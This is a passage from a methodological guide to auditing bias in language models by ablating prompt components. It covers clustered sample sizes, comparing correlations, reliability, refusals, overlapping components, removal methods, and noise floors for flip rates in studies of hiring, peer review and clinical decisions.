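The prompt set for the geographic study has 2,000 locations, but they don't provide the overwhelming evidence of a fall that the bottom row of the table implies, because nearby places resemble each other. Two towns 30 kilometres apart in Malawi have similar infant survival, and a language model probably has similar information about them. If deleting the address lowers the ratings across the whole country, the results from twenty Malawian towns all measure the same shift and are not independent evidence.

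The effective sample size is the number of unrelated observations that would give the same precision, as *Efficient design of geographically-defined clusters with spatial autocorrelation* (2020) defines it. For a single correlation, a rough formula applies when $N$ places fall into equal groups of $m$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\,ab}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the within-group correlations of the two variables. Take 100 countries with 20 places each, and suppose both the ratings and infant survival have a within-country correlation of 0.9. Then 2,000 places are worth 2,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.81), or about 122. These inputs are invented, but the reduction is not extreme by the standards of other spatial data. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) estimated effective sample sizes between 91 and 11,915 for test areas of 112,000 to 158,000 pixels.

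Countries aren't independent of each other either. In an example from *Neighbours and relatives*, the number of Nobel prizes a country has won correlates with its number of IKEA stores because northern Europe has many of both. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables for 236 nations, with neighbours resembling each other. When the resemblance was strong in both variables, ordinary regression found a relationship in as many as 77 percent of the datasets, compared with the expected 5 percent. Adding a separate baseline for each continent reduced this only to 35 percent.

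The practical remedy is to bootstrap by country. The auditor draws countries at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, and includes every location in each country drawn, along with its infant survival rate and both of its ratings. The auditor then computes the two correlations on this new sample, subtracts one from the other, and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the confidence interval. Because each location's two ratings stay together, the procedure accounts for their correlation without the auditor having to calculate $r_x$.

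For an audit within one country or city, where borders don't help group the data, the auditor can resample rectangular blocks of the map. *Using spatial modeling to address covariate measurement error* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to pick a sampled location at random, take all the data within a block around it, and repeat until the sample is full.

Block size is hard to choose because small blocks split clusters and make the interval too narrow, while large blocks may number only a dozen or two, which makes the interval unstable. In the satellite images, the effective sample size kept falling as the blocks grew. It makes sense to run the bootstrap by country and again by world region, and to distrust a result that holds only when the blocks are countries.

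Researchers disagree about how much to control for geography. Kunst, Besta and Obaidi (2026) defended their study of extremism in *Reply to Zadegan et al* after critics reanalysed it with a spatial model and one of its links, to terrorism, lost significance. They argued that terrorism is regional by nature, so the adjustment had probably removed what they wanted to study. The same objection applies to audits. A model that rates most of Africa low has a regional bias, and controlling for continent would hide much of it. Bootstrapping by country or region avoids this problem because it changes the width of the interval but not the estimated fall of 0.16.

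### Significant before, not significant after

Suppose the locations were equivalent to only 30 independent ones. The original correlation of 0.50 would be significantly different from zero (p = 0.004), and the correlation of 0.34 without the address would not (p = 0.07). With $r_x$ at 0.8, however, the test for the change gives $Z$ = 1.47, which is not significant. The loss of significance would therefore not show that the bias disappears without the address.

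Gelman and Stern (2006) described this mistake in the title of their paper, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. It can occur even when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of a p-value of 0.2, which nearly everyone would dismiss, and one of 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. The corresponding z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference of 1.53 would have a standard error of 1.41, so the two results would be compatible.

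García‐Pérez describes a study of 73 programming students whose grades correlated significantly with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand (−0.22) but not on the left (−0.13). A direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.46, so the two correlations did not differ significantly.

A correlation can also change significantly while remaining significantly different from zero. With 100 effective locations, correlations of 0.50 and 0.34 are both far from zero, but the direct test of the fall from one to the other gives $Z$ = 2.78. An auditor who checked only that the correlation "remained significant" would miss this fall. A non-significant change does not show that the correlation stayed the same, and an equivalence test is needed to support that conclusion.

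The same mistake is possible when comparing the two readouts. For GPT-3.5's attractiveness ratings, removing the address lowered the correlation by 0.16 with the most probable rating but did not change it with the weighted average. Concluding that the readout matters requires an interval for the difference between those two changes. The country bootstrap can provide this interval by computing all four correlations on each resample.

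### Noisier ratings

Even a fall that is certainly not luck may have nothing to do with bias. Random error in either variable pulls a correlation towards zero, by a factor that the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_X R_Y}$$

$R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two variables. A rating's reliability is the share of its variation between places that would reappear in a repeat measurement.

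Infant survival is the same before and after the ablation, so its reliability cancels out. If the true correlation hasn't moved, then

$$\frac{0.34}{0.50} = \sqrt{\frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}}}, \qquad \frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}} = 0.68^2 = 0.46.$$

If reliability fell to 46 percent of its former value, say from 0.90 to 0.42, that would account for the whole drop. The model's tendency to rate poorer places lower would be just as strong, but its ratings would be less consistent. Removing a prompt's clearest statement of where the place is could easily have this effect.

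When the auditor always takes the model's most likely answer, asking again gives the same number, so repeating the prompt can't be used to estimate random error. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, instead treat different wordings of the instruction and different orders of the answer options as repeat measurements. On multiple-choice tests, they found that a single version of the prompt measured question difficulty with a reliability of at most 0.65 for every model they tried.

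Running the same prompt many times is a poor substitute for collecting independent ratings, even when the answers vary. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings of an item provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Rewordings also offer a way to find out whether noise is to blame. Averaging the ratings over $K$ wordings raises the reliability from $R$ to

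$$R_K = \frac{KR}{1+(K-1)R}.$$

Suppose again that reliability fell from 0.90 to 0.42 and that infant survival is measured without error. Averaging the ratings over five wordings would raise the reliabilities to 0.98 and 0.78, and the correlations to about 0.52 and 0.47. The gap between the correlations would shrink from 0.16 to less than 0.06. If it stayed near 0.16 instead, noise from the wording would be a poor explanation for it.

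One could also estimate the true correlation by dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two estimated reliabilities, but this is risky because a reliability estimate near zero can make the result extremely large. When Li and Ni applied this textbook correction to two measures of how hard images are to classify, it gave correlations above 1 in magnitude for 70 of 100 image classes, including one of about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the division, which keeps the correction modest. For most audits, it is probably enough to report the reliabilities next to the uncorrected correlations.

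### Ties and refusals

Ties, a suspected factor in the geographic study, can lower a correlation even when the model's underlying preferences have not changed. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. In that study, language models graded AI-written answers to workplace tasks on a nine-point scale, and Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly all of them the same score. Among pairs of answers that human workers had scored differently, it gave different scores to only 5.1 percent. It ordered 63 percent of those correctly, but with each tie counted as half right, its overall accuracy was 50.7 percent, about the level of chance. An auditor can report the share of pairs with different ratings under each version of the prompt. If that share falls sharply when the address is removed, the correlation may have fallen because the ratings became coarser.

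Refusals change which places are in the calculation. Suppose a model rates every place when given the full prompt but declines to rate the poorest places when the address is removed. The remaining places differ less in infant survival, which generally weakens the correlation. In normally distributed data, losing the poorest 45 percent of cases lowers a correlation of 0.50 to 0.34. GPT-3.5 answered nearly every full attractiveness prompt, while other models refuse far more often. Refusals on that scale by GPT-3.5 would have been hard to overlook, though the study gives answer rates only for the full prompt.

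Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, show how selective refusal can distort a measured gap. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names. It labelled only about half of them, and those it left out were disproportionately older Black voters. Calculated from the model's labels, the gap in average age between White and Black voters was 6.0 years too large; the true gap was 4.3 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error due to selection but not the error due to wrong labels.

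In an ablation, the auditor should compute both correlations on the places that the model rated under both prompts. This makes the comparison fair, but only for those places, so the auditor should also report how infant survival differs between the places the model rated and those it refused to rate.

### Same order, smaller differences

A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so it can stay the same even when the bias has changed a lot. Lyu and Thompson give an example from grading. A worker scores five documents 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or higher is good enough to use, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order matches perfectly, but the worker accepts three documents and the model accepts none. Their data showed a similar pattern. Of 33 grading set-ups, 25 ranked at least 60 percent of pairs in the same order as the workers, counting ties as half. Yet across the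 33, the share of answers that the models found acceptable ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent, while the workers accepted 61.1 percent.

GPT-4 Turbo's weighted ratings for attractiveness are the most extreme case in the geographic study, with a correlation of 0.35 and a mean absolute deviation of only 0.02. Whether that is bias is debatable. The ratings lean consistently, but a user who saw them rounded to one decimal place might see almost no difference. A correlation alone can't resolve this question, so the auditor should also report a gap in rating points, such as the one between the richest and poorest fifths of the places.

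### A different anchor, a different verdict

All of this takes the anchor variable for granted. Here are four made-up places, ranked by two anchors and by a model's ratings before and after an ablation:

| Place | Infant survival | Population density | Rating with address | Rating without address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

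With infant survival as the anchor, the correlation falls from 1.0 to 0.6, while with population density it is 0.8 both times. An auditor would therefore call the result sensitive to the address if they used infant survival, but robust if they used population density.

Real anchors could easily diverge in this way. Infant survival differs mostly between countries, so losing the part of the prompt that names the country might well weaken a correlation with infant survival. Population density varies sharply within countries, and a list of nearby places with their distances gives a good deal of information about it. Manvi and colleagues use socioeconomic conditions as the default anchor but encourage auditors to switch anchors to uncover other biases.

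Switching anchors is fine if the auditor reports every anchor. It is a problem to choose one because it had the highest correlation under the original prompt, since part of its lead may be luck. If so, its correlation would tend to be lower when measured again, regardless of what the auditor removed.

Anchors also correlate with one another. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) measured how accurately models imitate the values of different countries' populations. For most models, accuracy rose with GDP per capita and internet use and fell with "power distance", an index of how far a society accepts unequal power. Since rich countries tend to have more internet users and lower power distance, the three correlations may reflect a single finding.

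Comparing anchors by their p-values repeats the earlier mistake about significance. Col and Chan studied how often countries were mentioned in unrelated answers. The rate was not significantly associated with GDP per capita or internet use, but it was with enrolment in higher education (rank correlation −0.20). They suggest that the kind of knowledge a country produces may matter more than how many of its people are online. They may be right, but the comparison needs a test of the difference between the correlations, which are again overlapping because they share the mention rate.

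With few units, the test will be inconclusive whichever anchor is used. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) correlates models' scores for 34 regional identities with regional GDP. Even if the regions were independent, a correlation of 0.50 across all 34 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0.19 to 0.72.

### Reporting a changed correlation

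1. Before running the ablation, choose the anchor, the readout and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Use the same places for both prompts. Report how many places and countries there are, both correlations, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings.
3. Give the change with a 95 percent interval from a bootstrap by country, and repeat it by region. Don't compare two p-values.
4. Report the answer rate and the share of untied pairs for each prompt, and recompute both correlations on the places with two ratings.
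5. Repeat both prompts in several wordings, report the reliability of each set of ratings, and check whether the change shrinks when you average over the wordings.
6. Give the gap in rating points between the richest and poorest fifths, before and after.

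## Removing a component when other parts carry the same information

If removing a component from a prompt doesn't change a bias statistic, either the component never mattered or another part of the prompt gave the model the same information. This makes it hard to interpret the result from Manvi and colleagues, who removed the coordinates and found that the correlation barely changed.

### Two components, four prompts

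Suppose a model's ratings of places have a correlation of 0.50 with infant survival whenever the model can tell where a place is, and zero otherwise. Either an address or a pair of coordinates is enough to identify the place. There are four possible prompts:

| | With coordinates | Without coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| With address | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Without address | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Removing either the address or the coordinates alone doesn't change the correlation, but removing both eliminates it. An auditor who removed one component at a time would miss the result in the bottom right cell and might report that the finding doesn't depend on location details.

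The interaction term measures how far two components depart from simply adding up. If $v$ is the bias statistic for a prompt that contains only the components in brackets, then

$$I = v(A,C) - v(A) - v(C) + v(\varnothing) = 0.50 - 0.50 - 0.50 + 0 = -0.50.$$

A negative value means that the components overlap.

Suppose a prompt gives a street on one line and a city on another, and the audit covers rich and poor neighbourhoods in several cities that are equally well off on average. Every city has a Washington Street, so the street alone doesn't identify a neighbourhood, and neither does the city alone. The correlation is 0.50 with both lines and zero with one or none, so the interaction term is 0.50 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +0.50. Removing either line lowers the correlation by 0.50, so adding the two falls would give 1.00, twice the original correlation.

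Shapley values offer a way to divide the credit. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a cooperative game. For two components, the address gets the average of what it adds to an empty prompt and what it adds to a prompt that already has the coordinates:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}[v(A) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{1}{2}[v(A,C) - v(C)]$$

In the first example this is half of 0.50 plus half of zero, or 0.25, and the coordinates also get 0.25. In the street and city example it is half of zero plus half of 0.50, which is 0.25 again. Here are both cases next to one in which the components simply add up:

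| | Either is enough | They add up | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Only one | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fall after removing one | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Interaction term | −0.50 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values always sum to the total, unlike the effects of single removals. But they are the same in all three columns, so readers can't use them to work out what would happen if a component were missing. Publishing the four cells is better because readers can calculate the rest from them.

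With more components, a Shapley value is the average amount a component adds across all the orders in which the prompt could be built up. The earlier *GeoLLM* results for GPT-3.5 include every combination of coordinates, address and nearby places except the empty prompt. If we assume that an empty prompt predicts nothing, the Shapley values are 0.08 for the coordinates, 0.28 for the address and 0.37 for the nearby places, which sum to the full prompt's 0.73. Removing only the address lowered the result by just 0.05, which made the address look almost unnecessary. Few audits can test every combination for long prompts, because each extra component doubles the number of combinations.

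Small interactions need some caution because they depend on the scale. If the correlation is 0.50 with both components, 0.354 with either one alone and zero with neither, the interaction term is about −0.21. Squaring the correlations removes the interaction, because 0.125 and 0.125 add up to 0.25. Complete overlap, as in the first example, would show up on either scale. The interaction term also combines four noisy estimates. If each has an independent error of 0.05, the term has an error of 0.10, compared with 0.07 for a single removal.

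### The order of removal

Some audits remove components cumulatively, which reaches the empty prompt but makes the results depend on the order of removal. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had a model write 100 résumés for job listings in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that are stereotypical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The résumés had no names. The team asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender, and removed the categories one after another, starting with hobbies and ending with languages.

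The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed members of a group and wrong guesses.

| Categories left | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that languages are enough to identify ethnicity, and the fourth row supports that. They also write that models infer ethnicity mainly from language, but this doesn't follow, because the ablation never removed the languages while keeping the other categories. Those categories included mosque volunteering, a Chinese chess club and the classical Indian dance Bharatanatyam, and a model could probably have guessed ethnicity from them alone.

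The gender column has the same problem in a milder form. Adding activities to languages raises the score by 0.300, while adding hobbies, such as building custom PCs or baking pastries, raises it by only 0.119. Hobbies were added last, when there was little left to gain, so activities may only appear to matter most. The four categories can be added in 24 orders, and in another order hobbies might have produced the largest gain.

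In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) noticed the gap and ran the missing test. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. Every version had the same language line, which listed professional-level English. Only a closing section on community work, activities and interests changed, to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or no particular background. Nine open-weight models then classified each candidate's background, with "cannot determine" as an option.

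On average, the models recovered the intended background 75.7 percent of the time, but that figure depends heavily on how Chen and Xiao mixed the hints. Every model was right every time when the hints were explicit, while accuracy ranged from 8.6 to 69.0 percent across models with the faintest hints. The result is still enough to reject the idea that deleting the language field would hide a candidate's background.

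### Signals that nobody put in

In both studies, the researchers added the cues. Group signals also occur in text where nobody added them, and an auditor who deletes the obvious ones may not know which ones remain.

*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, is a large example. A team from Bocconi University had six language models write résumés for 98 occupations and randomly told the models the applicant's gender. The baseline experiment produced 35,280 résumés, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). After the team removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81 percent accuracy. Giving the models more specific details about the applicant's education and experience reduced some of the differences in what they wrote.

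The remaining signal can be very small. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by three families of models. The researchers removed identifying details, replaced gendered words with neutral ones, and then used a statistical method to pick out the few words most predictive of gender. In all 30 runs and for all three families, the method picked *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker or specialist, which appeared more in the résumés written for women. The researchers found no consistent difference when they compared the résumés with standard lists of assertive and caring words, so an audit that looked only for stereotyped language would have missed the signal. Ethnicity, by contrast, left only a weak trace.

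Models can also recognise a text they have seen before. Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers in their peer-review audit, although it had no internet access and the journal had published the papers after the model's training ended. Earlier drafts and press coverage had apparently reached the training data. Deleting the author line would therefore not have blinded the model for most of these papers, and the team had to alter titles and abstracts until it could no longer identify the authors. They argue that researchers can blind a model mechanically and verifiably because it sees only the text it is given, but their own experience suggests that verifying the blinding is the hard part.

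*Automating inequality?* also points to a third reason why a removal might seem to do nothing, because its effects can cancel out. The average gap between men's and women's screening scores was close to zero, but the models penalised women in occupations where women are a minority and men where men are, as Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In occupations with fewer than 10 percent women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening. Deleting the gender from such a prompt might leave the average gap near zero while removing a real penalty in many occupations. Carrasco Farré recommends auditing one occupation at a time. An auditor running an ablation should likewise compare the gaps within each occupation before and after the removal.

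### Deleting, masking and replacing

So far "removing" has meant deleting. An auditor can also put in a placeholder, such as "Name: withheld", or replace the component with one drawn at random. These aren't three routes to the same neutral prompt. Suppose the invented hiring prompt gets an average rating of 4.0 under Emily Walsh and 3.6 under Lakisha Washington, and the versions without a fixed name get these:

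| Version | Rating | Emily compared with it | Lakisha compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name line deleted | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| "Name: withheld" | 3.7 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| One of the two names at random | 3.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Lakisha's name helps her compared with deleting the line but hurts her compared with using the placeholder. The gap between the two names is 0.4 in every row, and it is the only one of these figures that doesn't depend on how the auditor defines "no name". Shapley values also depend on how the auditor defines missing information, because the calculation of each one includes the value of an empty prompt.

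Deletion compares a prompt that has some information with one that lacks it. When the information is missing, the model may assume a default group or treat the application as incomplete. Tan and colleagues made their baseline by deleting the whole section on languages and interests. They considered neutral filler but reasonably decided that almost any language or hobby suggests some group. When the models compared each candidate with the baseline, all four ethnic groups won more than half the time on average. In occupations with a balance of men and women, the win rates were 0.648 for Chinese-associated résumés, 0.608 for Caucasian, 0.593 for Malay and 0.580 for Indian, where 0.5 would mean indifference. The models probably preferred résumés with an extra section rather than favouring all four groups, so the evidence about ethnicity is in the differences between the four rates.

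OpenAI's GPT-5-mini showed this effect most strongly. When the only addition was a line listing the candidate's languages, the Chinese-associated version had a win rate of 0.89 against the baseline, and the least successful language group had a win rate of about 0.76. Most of that advantage came from including any language line.

Chen and Xiao also tested a neutral section, so their results can be compared against two baselines, a deleted section and a neutral one. When the models had to choose between a résumé with the extra section and one without it, they chose the one with the section 64.8 percent of the time if it was neutral and 58.8 to 63.4 percent of the time if it suggested a background. Every background, including the Anglo one, therefore looks favoured against a deleted section and slightly disfavoured against a neutral one. None of these preferences was strong. When ties were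 allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie for at least 94 percent of pairs.

An unmodified document may not be a neutral baseline for comparing groups. *FAIRE* (2025), an audit of résumé scoring, found that GPT-4o-mini scored human-resources résumés 0.52 points lower than the originals when researchers added cues that the applicant was a man, and 0.34 points lower when the cues suggested a woman. Either result alone would look like a penalty for one gender, but comparing them shows a 0.18-point gap in favour of women and a larger drop for both genders, which might come from the editing itself.

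The Bocconi team's *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) preregistered three versions of the experiment, in which the prompt identifies the job seeker as a woman, identifies the job seeker as a man, or omits gender. The third version tests whether the résumés the model writes without gender information are more like those it writes for women or for men, but it can't replace the comparison between women and men.

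A placeholder keeps the prompt's layout, so the document doesn't become shorter or oddly formatted. But it also shows that someone has withheld the information, and a model may take it literally, as Llama 3.1-8B did when it wrote about "the kingdom of Unknown". Initials, an application number or something else a real applicant might use is probably less distracting than "withheld", though it may have its own associations.

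Random replacement gives the most natural prompts, since every one has an ordinary name or address. But it breaks the link between the component and the case only on average, and each prompt still signals some group. It also works badly when components overlap. If an auditor gives a village in Malawi a random address in Oslo but keeps its coordinates, the model gets two contradictory locations, and its rating will depend on which one it uses. That result is useful, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the address. To simulate a missing location, the auditor would have to replace the address, coordinates and nearby places with those of one other place.

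An auditor who has the resources should try at least two of the three removal methods. If deleting the component and replacing it with a placeholder lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion probably isn't an artifact of the removal method.

### A blinded control in peer review

Howell and colleagues used a blinded condition to test how a reviewer model responds when it sees no author. They sent GPT-4o-mini ten manuscripts, each with an author's name and university in some prompts and with neither in others. For each manuscript and each of the five review tasks, they collected 8,000 responses with an author and 50 without.

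Playing the reviewer, the model recommended rejecting 8.2 percent of the blinded submissions. The rate over all submissions was 6.7 percent. The team estimates that revealing the author lowers rejections by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rate. Because their regression has separate terms for prestige, gender and race, this estimate strictly applies to a White man at Harvard or Stanford, the reference case for all three. Adding the term for a less prestigious university gives the figures for the same man at Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus:

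| Change from the blinded version | Harvard or Stanford | Less prestigious university |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's quality score | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| Reviewer's quality score | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |

The manuscript does better with either author than with no author. If the blinded version were a neutral midpoint, we would expect a prestigious affiliation to help and a little-known one to hurt. An auditor who compared only the second column with the blinded control would conclude that the model favours authors from little-known universities. Comparing the two columns with each other reveals the bias, because the manuscript, the layout and the presence of an author are the same in both.

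The comparison with the blinded control is also much less precise than the paper suggests. The 500 blinded responses included 41 rejections (8.2 percent). The overall rate would have given 33 or 34, so the finding depends on seven or eight extra rejections. If the 500 responses are independent, the standard error of the blinded rate is about 1.2 percentage points, or slightly less after allowing for differences between manuscripts. The paper reports a standard error of 0.35 points for the effect of revealing the author. It groups responses by author name, and the blinded responses have no names, so they presumably form a single group. Standard errors calculated this way tend to be far too small when one condition has only one group. The drop in rejections may be real, but chance could plausibly explain it. Collecting more blinded responses would easily settle the question, at least for these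 ten manuscripts.

The team removed the name and the university together, so no prompt had only a name or only a university. Without those prompts, nobody can say whether a university alone would have lowered the rejection rate as much as both did. The published prompts also contain the line "[Blinded]: FALSE". If the blinded version had "TRUE" there, the model might have reviewed the paper more strictly because the line indicated that the author was hidden. The comparison between universities doesn't have this problem, because all the named prompts have the same line.

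A stronger design would include all four combinations of name and university, with equal numbers of responses in each, and would omit the line about blinding.

### From a component's role to the model's bias

If removing a component doesn't change the output, that shows at most that the component wasn't necessary in that prompt. It may still be necessary in a shorter prompt where no other part carries the same information. To show that a component is sufficient, the auditor has to keep it and remove the others.

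Removing the name can't measure how biased the model is. If an auditor deletes the name from two applications that differ only in the name, the applications become identical, so any remaining gap in how the model treats them is noise. The deletion guarantees this result, and the model may still treat an applicant named Lakisha Washington worse if her name appears in a reference letter. Deleting names might still be a sensible precaution for a company that screens applications.

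Leakage does not prove discrimination. A model that can infer a candidate's ethnicity may use it a lot, a little or hardly at all, so the effect has to be measured in the model's decisions. Chen and Xiao's models could often infer a candidate's background, but when they scored résumés from 0 to 100, any effect common to the minority backgrounds was smaller than 0.13 points. The shortlisting test was less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues found differences when résumés differed only in the languages listed, for jobs that required none of them. All four models tested this way favored the Chinese-associated version, but the gap between the best and worst groups' win rates ranged from 0.008 for a Mistral model to 0.133 for GPT-5-mini.

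## How much outputs change when nothing relevant changes

An audit's flip rate includes answers that changed only because the model's output is partly random or sensitive to any rewording. An auditor who finds that 15 percent of answers flip therefore has to determine how many would also flip when nothing relevant changes.

### Running the same prompt again

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this variation in a clinical agent, a model that works through a patient's case in steps from triage to paperwork. They wrote 16 synthetic cases, ran each one ten times without changing anything, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Ten runs give 45 pairs of runs to compare for each case and decision, or 4,320 pairs in all. The two runs disagreed in 374 of those pairs, a noise floor of 8.7 percent.

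How often runs disagreed varied widely by decision. Pairs of runs disagreed 2.2 percent of the time about sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent of the time about advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so the question may have been too vague. All the disagreement came from 21 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, with all ten runs agreeing in the rest.

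Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The two smallest models, each with about 4 billion parameters, had the lowest and highest floors, so size did not predict the floor. An auditor has to measure it for the model being audited.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero can lower the floor because the model then always picks its most probable next token. This removed all disagreement in three of the four models the team ran on its own computer. But the answers from gpt-oss-20b, which ran on a commercial service, still disagreed in 2.4 percent of pairs, down from 10.0 percent. Such services process many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the rounding in the calculations.

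Temperature zero also changes what the audit measures. Suppose a new name moves the probability of a yes from 0.49 to 0.51. At temperature zero the answer always changes from no to yes, although users who get randomly sampled answers would see a difference of only two percentage points. A move from 0.60 to 0.90 wouldn't change the temperature-zero answer. If the deployed system samples its answers, the audit should too.

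A pilot for the same study shows how easily noise can pass for a finding. With four cases and one run per version, changing the reference patient to a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions. Running the reference patient again changed 5. (Even that comparison had a flaw, because the model had declined one reference prompt and the team had reworded it.)

The floor and the flip rate also have to come from comparable pairs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, November 2026) compared patients using the same seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. When the prompt gave the patient's race and sex, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7 percent of pairs with different patients. Its noise floor was 17.9 percent, but that came from pairs with different seeds, so the lower flip rate doesn't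 show that changing the patient made the model more consistent. When the pairs with different patients also had different seeds, the flip rate was 19.3 percent, close to the floor.

### What a real effect adds to the flip rate

Let $p_0$ be the probability of a yes under the first version of a prompt and $p_1$ the probability under the second. With one independent answer to each, the answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

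$$F = p_0(1-p_1) + p_1(1-p_0) = p_0 + p_1 - 2p_0p_1.$$

Two runs of the first version disagree with probability $f_0 = 2p_0(1-p_0)$, and two runs of the second with probability $f_1 = 2p_1(1-p_1)$. The average of these two floors is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(f_0+f_1) = p_0 + p_1 - p_0^2 - p_1^2.$$

Subtracting this from $F$ leaves $p_0^2 + p_1^2 - 2p_0p_1$, which is a perfect square, so

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_0+f_1) + (p_1-p_0)^2.$$

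Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from this formula that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness. If the probability of a yes is 0.3 for one group and 0.4 for the other, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45, and the flip rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The gap of ten percentage points between the groups raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor.

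Auditors need to measure the noise floor, the rate at which two runs of the same prompt disagree, for both prompts being compared. Suppose the model answers yes with probability 0.7 on the first prompt and 0.8 on the second. The first prompt's floor is 0.42, and the flip rate between the two prompts is 0.38. An auditor who measured only the first floor would find fewer flips than noise alone seemed to produce, even though the probabilities differ by ten percentage points.

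The direction of the flips is much more informative than their number. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.3 before the change and 0.4 after it in each of 1,000 cases. On average, 280 answers change from no to yes and 180 from yes to no. McNemar's test compares only these two counts, which should be about equal if the change made no difference. A split of 280 to 180 is 4.7 standard errors from even, while the total of 460 flips is less than one standard error above the 450 expected from noise.

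A signed test still needs many cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which the second version raised the probability of a yes by 0.10 in every case. McNemar's test detected the effect in 94 percent of audits with 300 cases, 44 percent of those with 100, and almost none of those with 16.

The test also misses effects that cancel out. When half the cases moved up by 0.10 and half moved down, it gave a significant result in only 5 percent of the simulated audits with 300 cases, which is about the rate of false alarms. The auditor can find such effects by running each version several times per case, or by grouping the cases in advance, for example by occupation.

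In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b's flips split almost evenly, so it is unclear whether the names helped some applicants and hurt others or the flips were only noise. Repeated runs of each application could show which.

### Placebo edits

A repeated run uses the same prompt, but swapping a patient's gender changes several words, so the model might react to the new words without reacting to gender. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) removed randomness from the decoding and attributed the remaining changes in output to a phrase it had added about the patient. But the original prompts had no extra phrase, so the model may have been reacting to the additional text regardless of what it said.

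A placebo edit changes the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter, and the auditor compares its effect with that of the change under study. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases as placebos in *Compared to What?*. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after excluding those where gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1 percent, which was not a significant difference. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, a small but significant difference.

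A placebo edit has to be about as large as the edit it is compared with. In one set of medical cases, paraphrasing between 5 and 60 percent of the tokens raised the flip rate for one question from 6 to 14 percent. If an auditor compared a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of the whole case, the swap would look harmless.

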